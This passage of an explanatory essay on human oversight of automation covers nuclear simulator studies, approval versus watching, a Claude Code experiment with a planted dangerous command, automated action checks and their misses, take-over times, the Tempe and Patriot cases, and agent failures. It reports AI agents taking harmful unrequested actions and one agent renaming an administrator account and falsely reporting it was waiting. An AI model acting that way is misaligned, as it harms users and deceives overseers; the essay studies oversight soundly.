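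This objection matters for anyone overseeing an AI agent. When a coding agent halts because the database is offline, the programmer can easily tell that something is wrong. It is more worrying when an agent mistakes a table of customer records for an unused one and deletes it without pausing. The nuclear crews' situation was closer to the first case. But real operators face both kinds of trouble, and another critic of the study accepted the stuck valve as representative of many failures in practice.

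Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. This matters less for oversight, where the prediction about failures is the important part, and the study did measure how crews performed after something went wrong.

With only eight crews, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate negative effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this and the other objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the statistical power to 0.94, and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a good answer to the objection about eight crews, but power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so the analysis could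 still have missed a smaller one.

The result for situation awareness is harder to defend. At the end of each run, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers scored how often those ratings agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The timing is also a problem because by the end of a run a crew may have worked out what it had failed to understand earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning waited because stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work. They also noted that the meta-analysis had included some very indirect measures, such as the failure to notice wrong advice. But an overseer has to understand the situation while there is still time to act, and ratings made at the end of a run don't measure that.

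The fifth objection, from Wickens and colleagues, was that the operators' own reports deserved more weight because the results were so clear. With more automation, the operators felt that they cooperated less well with the system and had more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning give a partial eta squared (roughly the share of the remaining variation that the conditions account for) of 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for the out-of-the-loop difficulties. They replied that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system.

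Both readings are possible. Experienced operators may sense that they would struggle in a harder emergency than the one they faced, and a designer would be unwise to ignore that sense. But the ratings don't show that any crew reacted late or did the wrong thing.

Two other simulator experiments in the same presentation are less open to some of these objections. One, run on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, did measure routine performance. Automated procedures made the work more efficient and did not detectably worsen performance after a failure. But most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

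In the other experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts searched the performance data, videos and logs for signs that operators had lost track. They marked 17 cases as probable and 127 as showing no such problem. After studying the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. Because the level of automation was high throughout, this experiment can't show whether a lower level would have been better or worse.

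Aviation accident records show that the out-of-the-loop problem affects trained professionals in complex settings, not only students in laboratories. Wickens and colleagues observe that accident reports often name lost situation awareness as a possible cause. In Gawron's 2019 list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% involved crews who had lost track of what was happening. But a list of accidents leaves out all the flights on which a crew noticed the problem and recovered, so it can't show whether crews fail more often at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

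### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the valve led to a wider one. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define failure either so narrowly or so broadly that nobody can say which events would test a prediction. They proposed three categories:

- **Elementary failures** are breakdowns in the automation itself, such as a loss of power or a programming error.
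- **Systemic failures** arise from the way the parts of a larger system work together. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a faulty altimeter caused the automatic throttle to cut engine power during the approach to Amsterdam, as if the aircraft were already touching down.
- **Breakdowns in interaction** occur when the design doesn't suit the people who use it, for instance because the automation has switched to a mode that they cannot see.

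The journal published fifteen commentaries, and several called for a different scheme. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, looked beyond the single operator to systems of many people and machines. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification and pointed out that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as an automation failure, whatever the technical cause. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, also from 2024, argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state, including when the automation "performs as designed" and an accident still follows.

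Much of the dispute about the nuclear study depends on the definition of automation failure. The study is evidence against the lumberjack effect only if the stuck valve counts as an automation failure, as it does under a broad definition. Under a narrow one, the effect hasn't yet been tested with nuclear crews. The broad definition suits oversight better, because an overseer has to prevent harm from a misled system as well as from a broken one. But the meta-analysis then supports less than it seemed to, because its measure of performance after a failure comes entirely from total breakdowns in which people had to resume the task by hand.

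Research on automated driving is just as narrow. In another of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures in these studies into the three categories and found only two studies with a systemic failure. Critics of the scheme pointed out that nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the three kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and have begun to test systemic failures with nuclear operators.

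The way experimenters schedule failures also limits what they can find. In most experiments the automation fails several times in one session, at random. Participants soon learn to expect trouble, and people usually detect later failures better than the first. In the nuclear study, every crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four runs, although Jamieson and Skraaning report that many crews still didn't settle on the right remedy. Workers who use a very reliable system may go months without seeing it fail, so they could handle their first failure worse than participants in the experiments do. Random failures also bias results in the opposite direction, because participants can't learn in which situations the system is unreliable, as people often can at work.

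### From a correlation to a single deployment

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much one contrary study should count. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack effect as a universal prediction, which a realistic experiment can contradict. Its defenders take it to mean that more automation makes problems more likely, but not certain, when the automation fails. The second reading fits the mixed results better, but it also means that a particular company can't use the effect to predict what will happen to its own overseers.

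If the average tau of −0.34 came from a single set of comparisons with no ties, the less automated condition would have done better after a breakdown in about 67 of every 100 pairs, and the more automated one in the other 33. That is better than chance and enough for a first guess about which of two designs will leave people better prepared. The real data contain many ties, so these numbers are only rough. They also apply to two versions of one system, tested on the same task with similar people, whereas two companies with different agents, staff and work differ in far more than their degree of automation.

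Researchers may not be able to agree on how to rank scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios this way, using records of how many automatic devices had acted and for how long. Almost any order was possible, depending on how they combined the records.

Ranks also don't measure amounts. For example, when a company gives its coding agent more autonomy, the share of harmful commands that its programmers recognise might fall from 80% to 70%. At a second company, the same change might lower the share from 20% to 10%. If both differences are significant, each company has a tau of −1. Yet the first company's programmers still recognise 70% of harmful commands with the more autonomous agent, more than three times the share that the second company's programmers recognised with the less autonomous one.

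The experiment also measures a different ability from the one these companies need. Its participants know that their expert system has stopped, and it tests how well they take over. A programmer at a permission prompt has to notice that a working agent is about to do something harmful. Loss of awareness may damage both abilities, but someone can be slow to take over a task and still be quick to spot a bad command. The first company could treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to check its programmers again after making the agent more autonomous, but it would need that check to find out whether they still catch 70%.

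## Do people catch more when they approve each action than when they watch?

Approving each action should prevent more harm than watching, as long as it doesn't make people worse at recognising harmful actions. Researchers in aviation and robotics have studied this choice as *management by consent*, where the automation acts only after the operator agrees, and *management by exception*, where it acts unless the operator objects. These are the gate and the switch at levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale.

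The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control, though a pilot who feels in control can still approve a mistake. The pilots leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

### Pilots who agreed to flawed changes

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot would ideally notice before letting the automation go ahead.

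The conflicts were of two kinds that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had defined. A goal conflict is an instruction that is wrong for the situation, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and allowed the change, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

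Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check their instruments for the changes they expect, and they don't expect this one. A programmer who approves a command to delete temporary files could overlook a second folder in the same command for the same reason.

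Trust also mattered. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has little reason to question an instruction. But low trust in the automation also contributed, so telling overseers to be more suspicious of a machine may not make them better at catching its mistakes.

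These experiments show that trained professionals can approve actions they should have refused. The experiments didn't include a group that could only veto actions, so they can't show whether the pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts in that role.

### Approval and veto with several drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had twelve participants supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, consent (approving each action) and exception (watching and stepping in when needed). The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. Consent had advantages over both alternatives. However, Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

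Cummings and Mitchell also ran their own experiment, in which 12 participants each supervised four armed drones. Three participants used each of four versions of the control software. In three versions, the operator had to give every order to arm and fire. To help with scheduling, one of these had a table, one had a timeline, and one had a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. In the fourth version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' warning.

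When plans changed often, the operators who received recommendations did worst. They kept asking to postpone strikes, which added to their workload. Cummings and Mitchell treat this version as the closest to management by consent and conclude that consent performed worst. But the operators with the table or the plain timeline also had to order every shot, and they did better, so the result counts more against a distracting scheduling aid than against approval.

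The experiment also counted eight strikes on targets that commanders had cancelled, seven of them in the sessions with frequent changes. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) concluded that the veto version performed best on several measures but destroyed more friendly targets. Cummings and Mitchell took this as a sign of automation bias and warned against management by exception where a wrong action would have severe consequences.

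That advice is sensible for weapons, but eight strikes are weak evidence for it, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The operators with the plain table had to order every shot themselves, yet they made more wrong strikes than the two groups with a timeline and no veto.

### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

A much larger experiment tested people who approve the actions of an AI agent. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to show users a permission prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions for individual and team subscribers would start in a mode where an AI model reviews the agent's actions instead (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's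 explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

To compare the check with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

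Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

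Every dangerous command reached the tester, so *s* in the formula was 1, and a refusal would have stopped the command. The 13.6% is therefore an estimate of *d* × *a*, the chance that the overseer recognises the harm and acts on it. It is close to the 15% in the invented example of a programmer who barely reads the prompts.

The table also suggests that a human reviewer would add little to the check. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People and the check therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some were less obviously dangerous than others. If every command had needed approval from both, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

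Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each session contained only one dangerous command, so the comparison is largely between different testers. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts might help, but probably wouldn't be enough.

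### How far the result applies

The testers were not working in their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer responsible for real customer data. They may also have known less about what a command would destroy. Some may have recognised the danger but approved the command anyway because they assumed a test environment was safe. In that case, the problem was a low *a*, and they would do better at work.

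Other features of the experiment could have made the testers look better than they are. People who know someone is evaluating them may read more carefully than usual. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is also easier to spot than a harmful step that seems to be part of it.

The automated check, which looks for actions the user hasn't authorised, would also catch a conspicuous command more easily. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses the researchers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. With only 52 cases, the miss rate is a rough estimate, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

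False alarms also matter, because a check could stop most dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything. In the earlier tests, this check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic said the check was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August 2026 it still recommended that users review risky changes to production systems themselves. This advice depends on users reviewing carefully, and the experiment suggests that a permission prompt doesn't make them do so.

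The experiment compared a human gate with an automated gate. It had no group that watched the agent and could press a key to stop it, so it can't show whether watchers would have caught more than 13.6%.

### Approval rates in everyday use

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve actions without reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may well be right, but if one in every thousand proposed commands were harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users do. Telling attentive users from inattentive ones requires knowing which commands deserved a refusal, and in the experiment this was known because the command was planted.

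Users treat another gate in the same product very differently, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The agent waits for a human decision in both cases, so the human's position and the level of automation are the same. But a plan covers more work than a single command, and the user is likely to have an opinion about it. Many of the rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39% is a poor measure of harm prevented, just as the 97% is a poor measure of inattention. The rejections do show that people will use a gate when the decision seems worth making.

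By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. A company might still describe a programmer with such rules as "in the loop", although many harmful commands would run without a prompt.

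Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used the automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with the automated check, 2.4% did.

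This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random. The automated check was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing less risky work.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If each mode had ten sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, the percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. A fair comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count the harm across all their sessions.

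### Watching a system that usually works

Watchers also have trouble paying attention. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiments on complacency. In a simulated flight task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system failed to correct a fault, the participant had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

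Participants whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose system had changing reliability caught about four in five. Both groups watched and could step in, so their position can't explain the difference. People seem to have less reason to check a system that behaves predictably. In a second experiment, participants had no other tasks and caught nearly all the failures even when reliability was constant. Complacency therefore depended on the person's other tasks as well as the system's record. A programmer who reads email while an agent works is more like the participants in the first experiment than those in the second.

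*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared manual driving with SAE Level 2 automation, in which the driver supervises.

Drivers looked at the road less with the automation on. The average difference was about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. Some of the extra glances away from the road went to the instrument panel, which a supervising driver may have good reason to check, but drivers also looked more at other places.

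The evidence that drivers turned to other tasks, such as using a phone, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi found a small increase overall, but it came mainly from three groups in simulators. The seven groups on real roads showed no significant change. But in some individual studies, drivers who were already used to such systems spent more time on other tasks. People who watch a system may therefore become less attentive as they get used to it, much as people who answer permission prompts seem to.

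Vasta and Biondi also found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising and driving, so drivers didn't simply gain spare capacity to look for danger.

These studies measure attention, and a driver who looks away more often doesn't necessarily miss more hazards. They also compare watching with doing the task by hand, not with approving each action, so they can't show whether watching is worse than approving.

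### When approval beats watching

Neither approving nor watching is better in general. Ruff and colleagues compared the two most directly, and only the first of their studies found an advantage for approval. Most of the other evidence covers one position at a time. The 13.6% of Anthropic's testers can't be fairly compared with the one-third or four-fifths of the watchers in 1993, because those watchers faced frequent failures in a simple display, while each tester met a single dangerous command, and rare errors are harder to catch. Results also differ widely within each position, between the two groups of watchers in 1993 and between testers early and late in a session.

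People still catch more when they approve each action than when they watch with equal attention, but a watcher could match Anthropic's testers without being very attentive. The invented watcher in the earlier example saw 60% of harmful actions, and 80% of that watcher's interventions worked in time. Such a watcher would match the testers by recognising and acting on only about 28% of the harmful actions they saw.

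A company can also combine watching and approving. In Claude Code's new default mode, the user normally watches or does something else while an automated check reviews the agent's actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software returns to manual approval. Users therefore see approval prompts only after signs of trouble, which should give them more reason to read the prompts. Anthropic hasn't reported how many dangerous commands people catch in that situation.

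Which method catches more can also depend on how fast the harm happens. If an agent can delete a customer database in under a second, a person watching with a stop key will almost never press it in time. A programmer who approves each command before it runs will prevent more harm, even if they refuse only one dangerous command in seven.

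## How much time does an overseer have, and how much is needed?

Some mistakes do their damage in under a second, like the deleted database, but others take minutes or hours. The *intervention window* is the time between the first sign of an error that the overseer could see and the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any more. An overseer can stop the error only if

intervention window > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + delay before the system obeys

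It is easy to forget that a system needs time to stop after the overseer intervenes. A car takes time to brake, and an agent may finish its current command before it responds to the stop key.

The window for catching an error varies from one error to the next, even within one system. An agent might overwrite a file instantly and then spend an hour building a repair on a wrong diagnosis. A programmer on the loop can't prevent the first mistake but has plenty of time to catch the second. The ten-level scale doesn't capture this difference either. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto, which could be one second or one day.

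A programmer at an approval gate can take as long as they like to review a command, but people may not use that time, as the testers who approved a dangerous command show.

### A twelve-second window

In an invented example, an agent shows the wrong file path on the screen 12 seconds before it takes an irreversible step. The user looks at the screen once every 60 seconds, regardless of what the agent is doing, and so has a 20% chance (12/60) of seeing the error before the step. If reading the line and stopping the agent take 8 seconds, the user has to look within the first 4 seconds, and so can stop only about 7% of such errors (4/60).

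More generally, for a window *W*, a response time *R* and an interval *T* between looks:

share of errors the user can stop = (*W* − *R*) / *T*

The share is zero if the response takes longer than the window, and it reaches 100% once the window is as long as *R* and *T* together.

This user recognises every error on the screen and always acts on it, so *d* and *a* in the earlier formula are both 1. The result is low because *s* is 0.2 and *t* is one third. Training the user to recognise errors better would not help, but raising *s* or *t* could help a lot.

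| Change | Window | Response time | Time between looks | Errors the user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 s | 8 s | 60 s | 7% |
| The user responds twice as fast | 12 s | 4 s | 60 s | 13% |
| The user looks twice as often | 12 s | 8 s | 30 s | 13% |
| The agent waits 30 s longer before the step | 42 s | 8 s | 60 s | 57% |
| The agent waits 56 s longer before the step | 68 s | 8 s | 60 s | 100% |

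### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured response times most thoroughly in automated cars. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. When the car signals the participant to take over, or something happens on the road, the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car, covering 4,556 participants in total. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

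Part of this range exists because people use the time they have. The drivers with the longest average had a 60-second countdown. In experiments that compared long and short time budgets, drivers with the long one took 1.35 seconds more on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to. A slow response in a calm situation doesn't show that the driver would be slow in an emergency. Some studies also found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard, so a fast response isn't necessarily a good one.

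Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. Its baseline is an urgent situation in a car at SAE Level 3 or above, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road until the car signals them to take over. The signal includes a sound, there is no other traffic to consider, and the driver is looking at something else but has empty hands. In this situation, the model estimates that drivers take 2.15 seconds on average to take over. The table shows how the estimate changes when one condition changes.

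| Change from the baseline | Estimated average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Level 2 car, which the driver has to supervise | 1.62 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The level of automation affects takeover time, but the difference of about half a second is no larger than the effect of holding a device. Experience also matters. In direct comparisons, drivers took back control a full second faster the second time than the first. This makes it hard to apply the averages to real overseers, who may be facing their first emergency.

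The averages may also be too low because they leave out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses and decline to recommend a safe time budget. Only five of the studies used a real car.

The figures in seconds don't carry over to people who oversee AI agents. A driver looks up at a familiar kind of scene, whereas a programmer may have to read fifty lines of unfamiliar code. But programmers, too, probably respond more slowly when they are busy with something else and nothing alerts them.

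### Hands on the wheel

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions of when manual driving starts. One is physical readiness, such as having hands back on the wheel, which a driver can reach before knowing whether the next lane is free. The other is conscious control, when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes.

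They chose the second definition because earlier studies had found that the time to physical readiness varies little between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. A rule that requires hands on the wheel therefore shortens the time to act but may leave the time to understand unchanged. Even the second definition is only a stand-in for understanding. Researchers usually record when the wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel, and a startled driver can do either without understanding the scene.

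For this reason, Liang and colleagues say that a time budget should include a buffer on top of the take-over time. In ten studies that recommended a budget, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. The buffer figure is rough because in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. But an early experiment supports adding a buffer, since drivers who had 7 seconds, one of the most common budgets in this research, still had low situation awareness.

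A very long time budget can also cause trouble, because a driver who gets a request long before anything seems wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues want cars to adapt the budget to the driver and the situation, which requires the car to predict how long the driver will need. Some signals for this prediction, such as heart rate, are still unreliable.

### The crash in Tempe

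On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

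| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Last chance to brake hard and stop in time |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second |
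| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The estimate goes as low as two seconds because drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB concluded that two to four seconds would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

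Zhang and colleagues' model implies an average take-over time of about 1.8 seconds for a supervising driver who has no other task and gets no warning in an urgent situation. If the lower estimate of two seconds is right, many attentive drivers would have braked too late to stop, though they would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

The operator had about one second to react. Records showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving. The longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, several times longer than the whole window in the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

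The car's design also wasted time. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a second, partly to avoid braking hard for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. It didn't alert the operator during that second, though an alert would have helped little because the average driver needs more than 1.2 seconds to respond.

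An automatic brake could still have helped. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

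### The Patriot shootings

A longer window may still be too short if the overseer has more to find out. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units using the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot's software had misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that these were two of 11 Patriot engagements by US units.

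Patriot can engage targets automatically while operators monitor it, or leave more to the operators in a semi-automatic mode (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005, *The Human Side of Automation*). In the Tornado case, people could have prevented the shot. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

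The crew had about a minute to decide, at least fifteen times as long as an attentive operator would have had in Tempe. That was more than enough time to hold fire, but the crew first had to discover that the classification was wrong. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, listed this among several contributory factors. The Defense Science Board (2005) said that Patriot units were often poorly connected to other air-defence systems, which might have had better information. A crew in that position could easily need more than a minute to understand the situation.

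Waiting would probably have helped, because the Patriot system was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, the Patriot crew would have had little time left to defend themselves, and waiting could have killed them.

Training pushed crews to fire quickly. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two mistaken shots were about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the US engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of the threats a system reports can be false even if it rarely misclassifies an aircraft.

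The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. The additions matter because a crew with more control but the same information would still have had only a minute to identify the target.

### Errors that start early

AI agents on long tasks can leave their overseers much more time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They had an AI model read every run and record where the error began and when the failure became visible. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a one-hour run, that gap would be about 40 minutes.

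In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the failure, so a person reading along would have had some chance to intervene. The agents mostly ignored this evidence.

But an overseer can have much more time to rescue a task than to prevent a particular harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, through the company chat, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own administrator account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. An overseer would have had most of that time to rescue the task, but only a moment to stop the agent from renaming the account.

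Most of the 95 runs were attempts to answer questions, where an error does little damage until somebody relies on the answer. Agents that change files and accounts as they work probably give an overseer less time to catch an error before it does damage.

### Several agents at once

A person who starts several agents has to divide the same attention among them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists who studied the control of robots, proposed a simple estimate of how many machines one person can manage, called *fan-out*:

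fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can handle, is 10/2 + 1 = 6, because the person has time to deal with the other five while one works.

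This assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. Real agents get stuck at irregular times, and two or three may need help at once. In the next table, both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes. The user helps one agent at a time.

| Agents | Share of time the user is busy | Average wait before the user gets to an agent | Agents working at any moment |
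|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 20 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |

If the agents needed help in perfect turns, five of the six would always be working, but with irregular turns only four are, and each agent that needs help waits almost three minutes on average. Adding two more agents gets little more work done but nearly doubles the wait. The true limit is probably even lower, since the user also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that raises the interaction time from 2 minutes to 4, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5.

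An agent that stops at a permission prompt loses only time while it waits for the user, but if it carries on with a mistaken plan, the wait uses up the intervention window. If the user in the twelve-second example had six agents and looked at one screen every 60 seconds, they would see each agent only once every six minutes and could stop about 1% of the errors instead of 7%.

Fan-out also depends on an accurate estimate of neglect time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that a benchmark's *time horizon* is not the time an agent can safely work unattended. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that an agent completes half the time. If a ten-hour horizon were used as the neglect time, with 2 minutes of interaction, the formula would give a fan-out of 301 agents, each of which would fail half of its ten-hour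 tasks. A neglect time for oversight should end before the agent is likely to do something that the user could no longer prevent.

### Making the window longer

The simplest way to give an overseer more time is to make the system wait before a harmful step. In the twelve-second example, an extra 56 seconds let the user stop every error, provided the user kept looking once a minute. The delay has to come before the dangerous action, whereas Uber's one-second delay came before the braking and used up time the car needed to slow down.

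An agent that waits 56 seconds before each of 100 commands loses more than an hour and a half, so it makes sense to delay only the steps that nobody can undo. A delay is also a poor choice where waiting is dangerous, as it seemed to be for the Patriot crew.

*Staged release* applies a change to a few people first. Suppose a coding agent changes the prices in a shop with 10,000 customers, but only 100 of them get the new prices on the first day. An overseer may be too late to protect those 100 customers but has a day to protect the other 9,900. This works only if the error shows up during the first stage, so the overseer would miss a mistake that appears only in the annual invoice.

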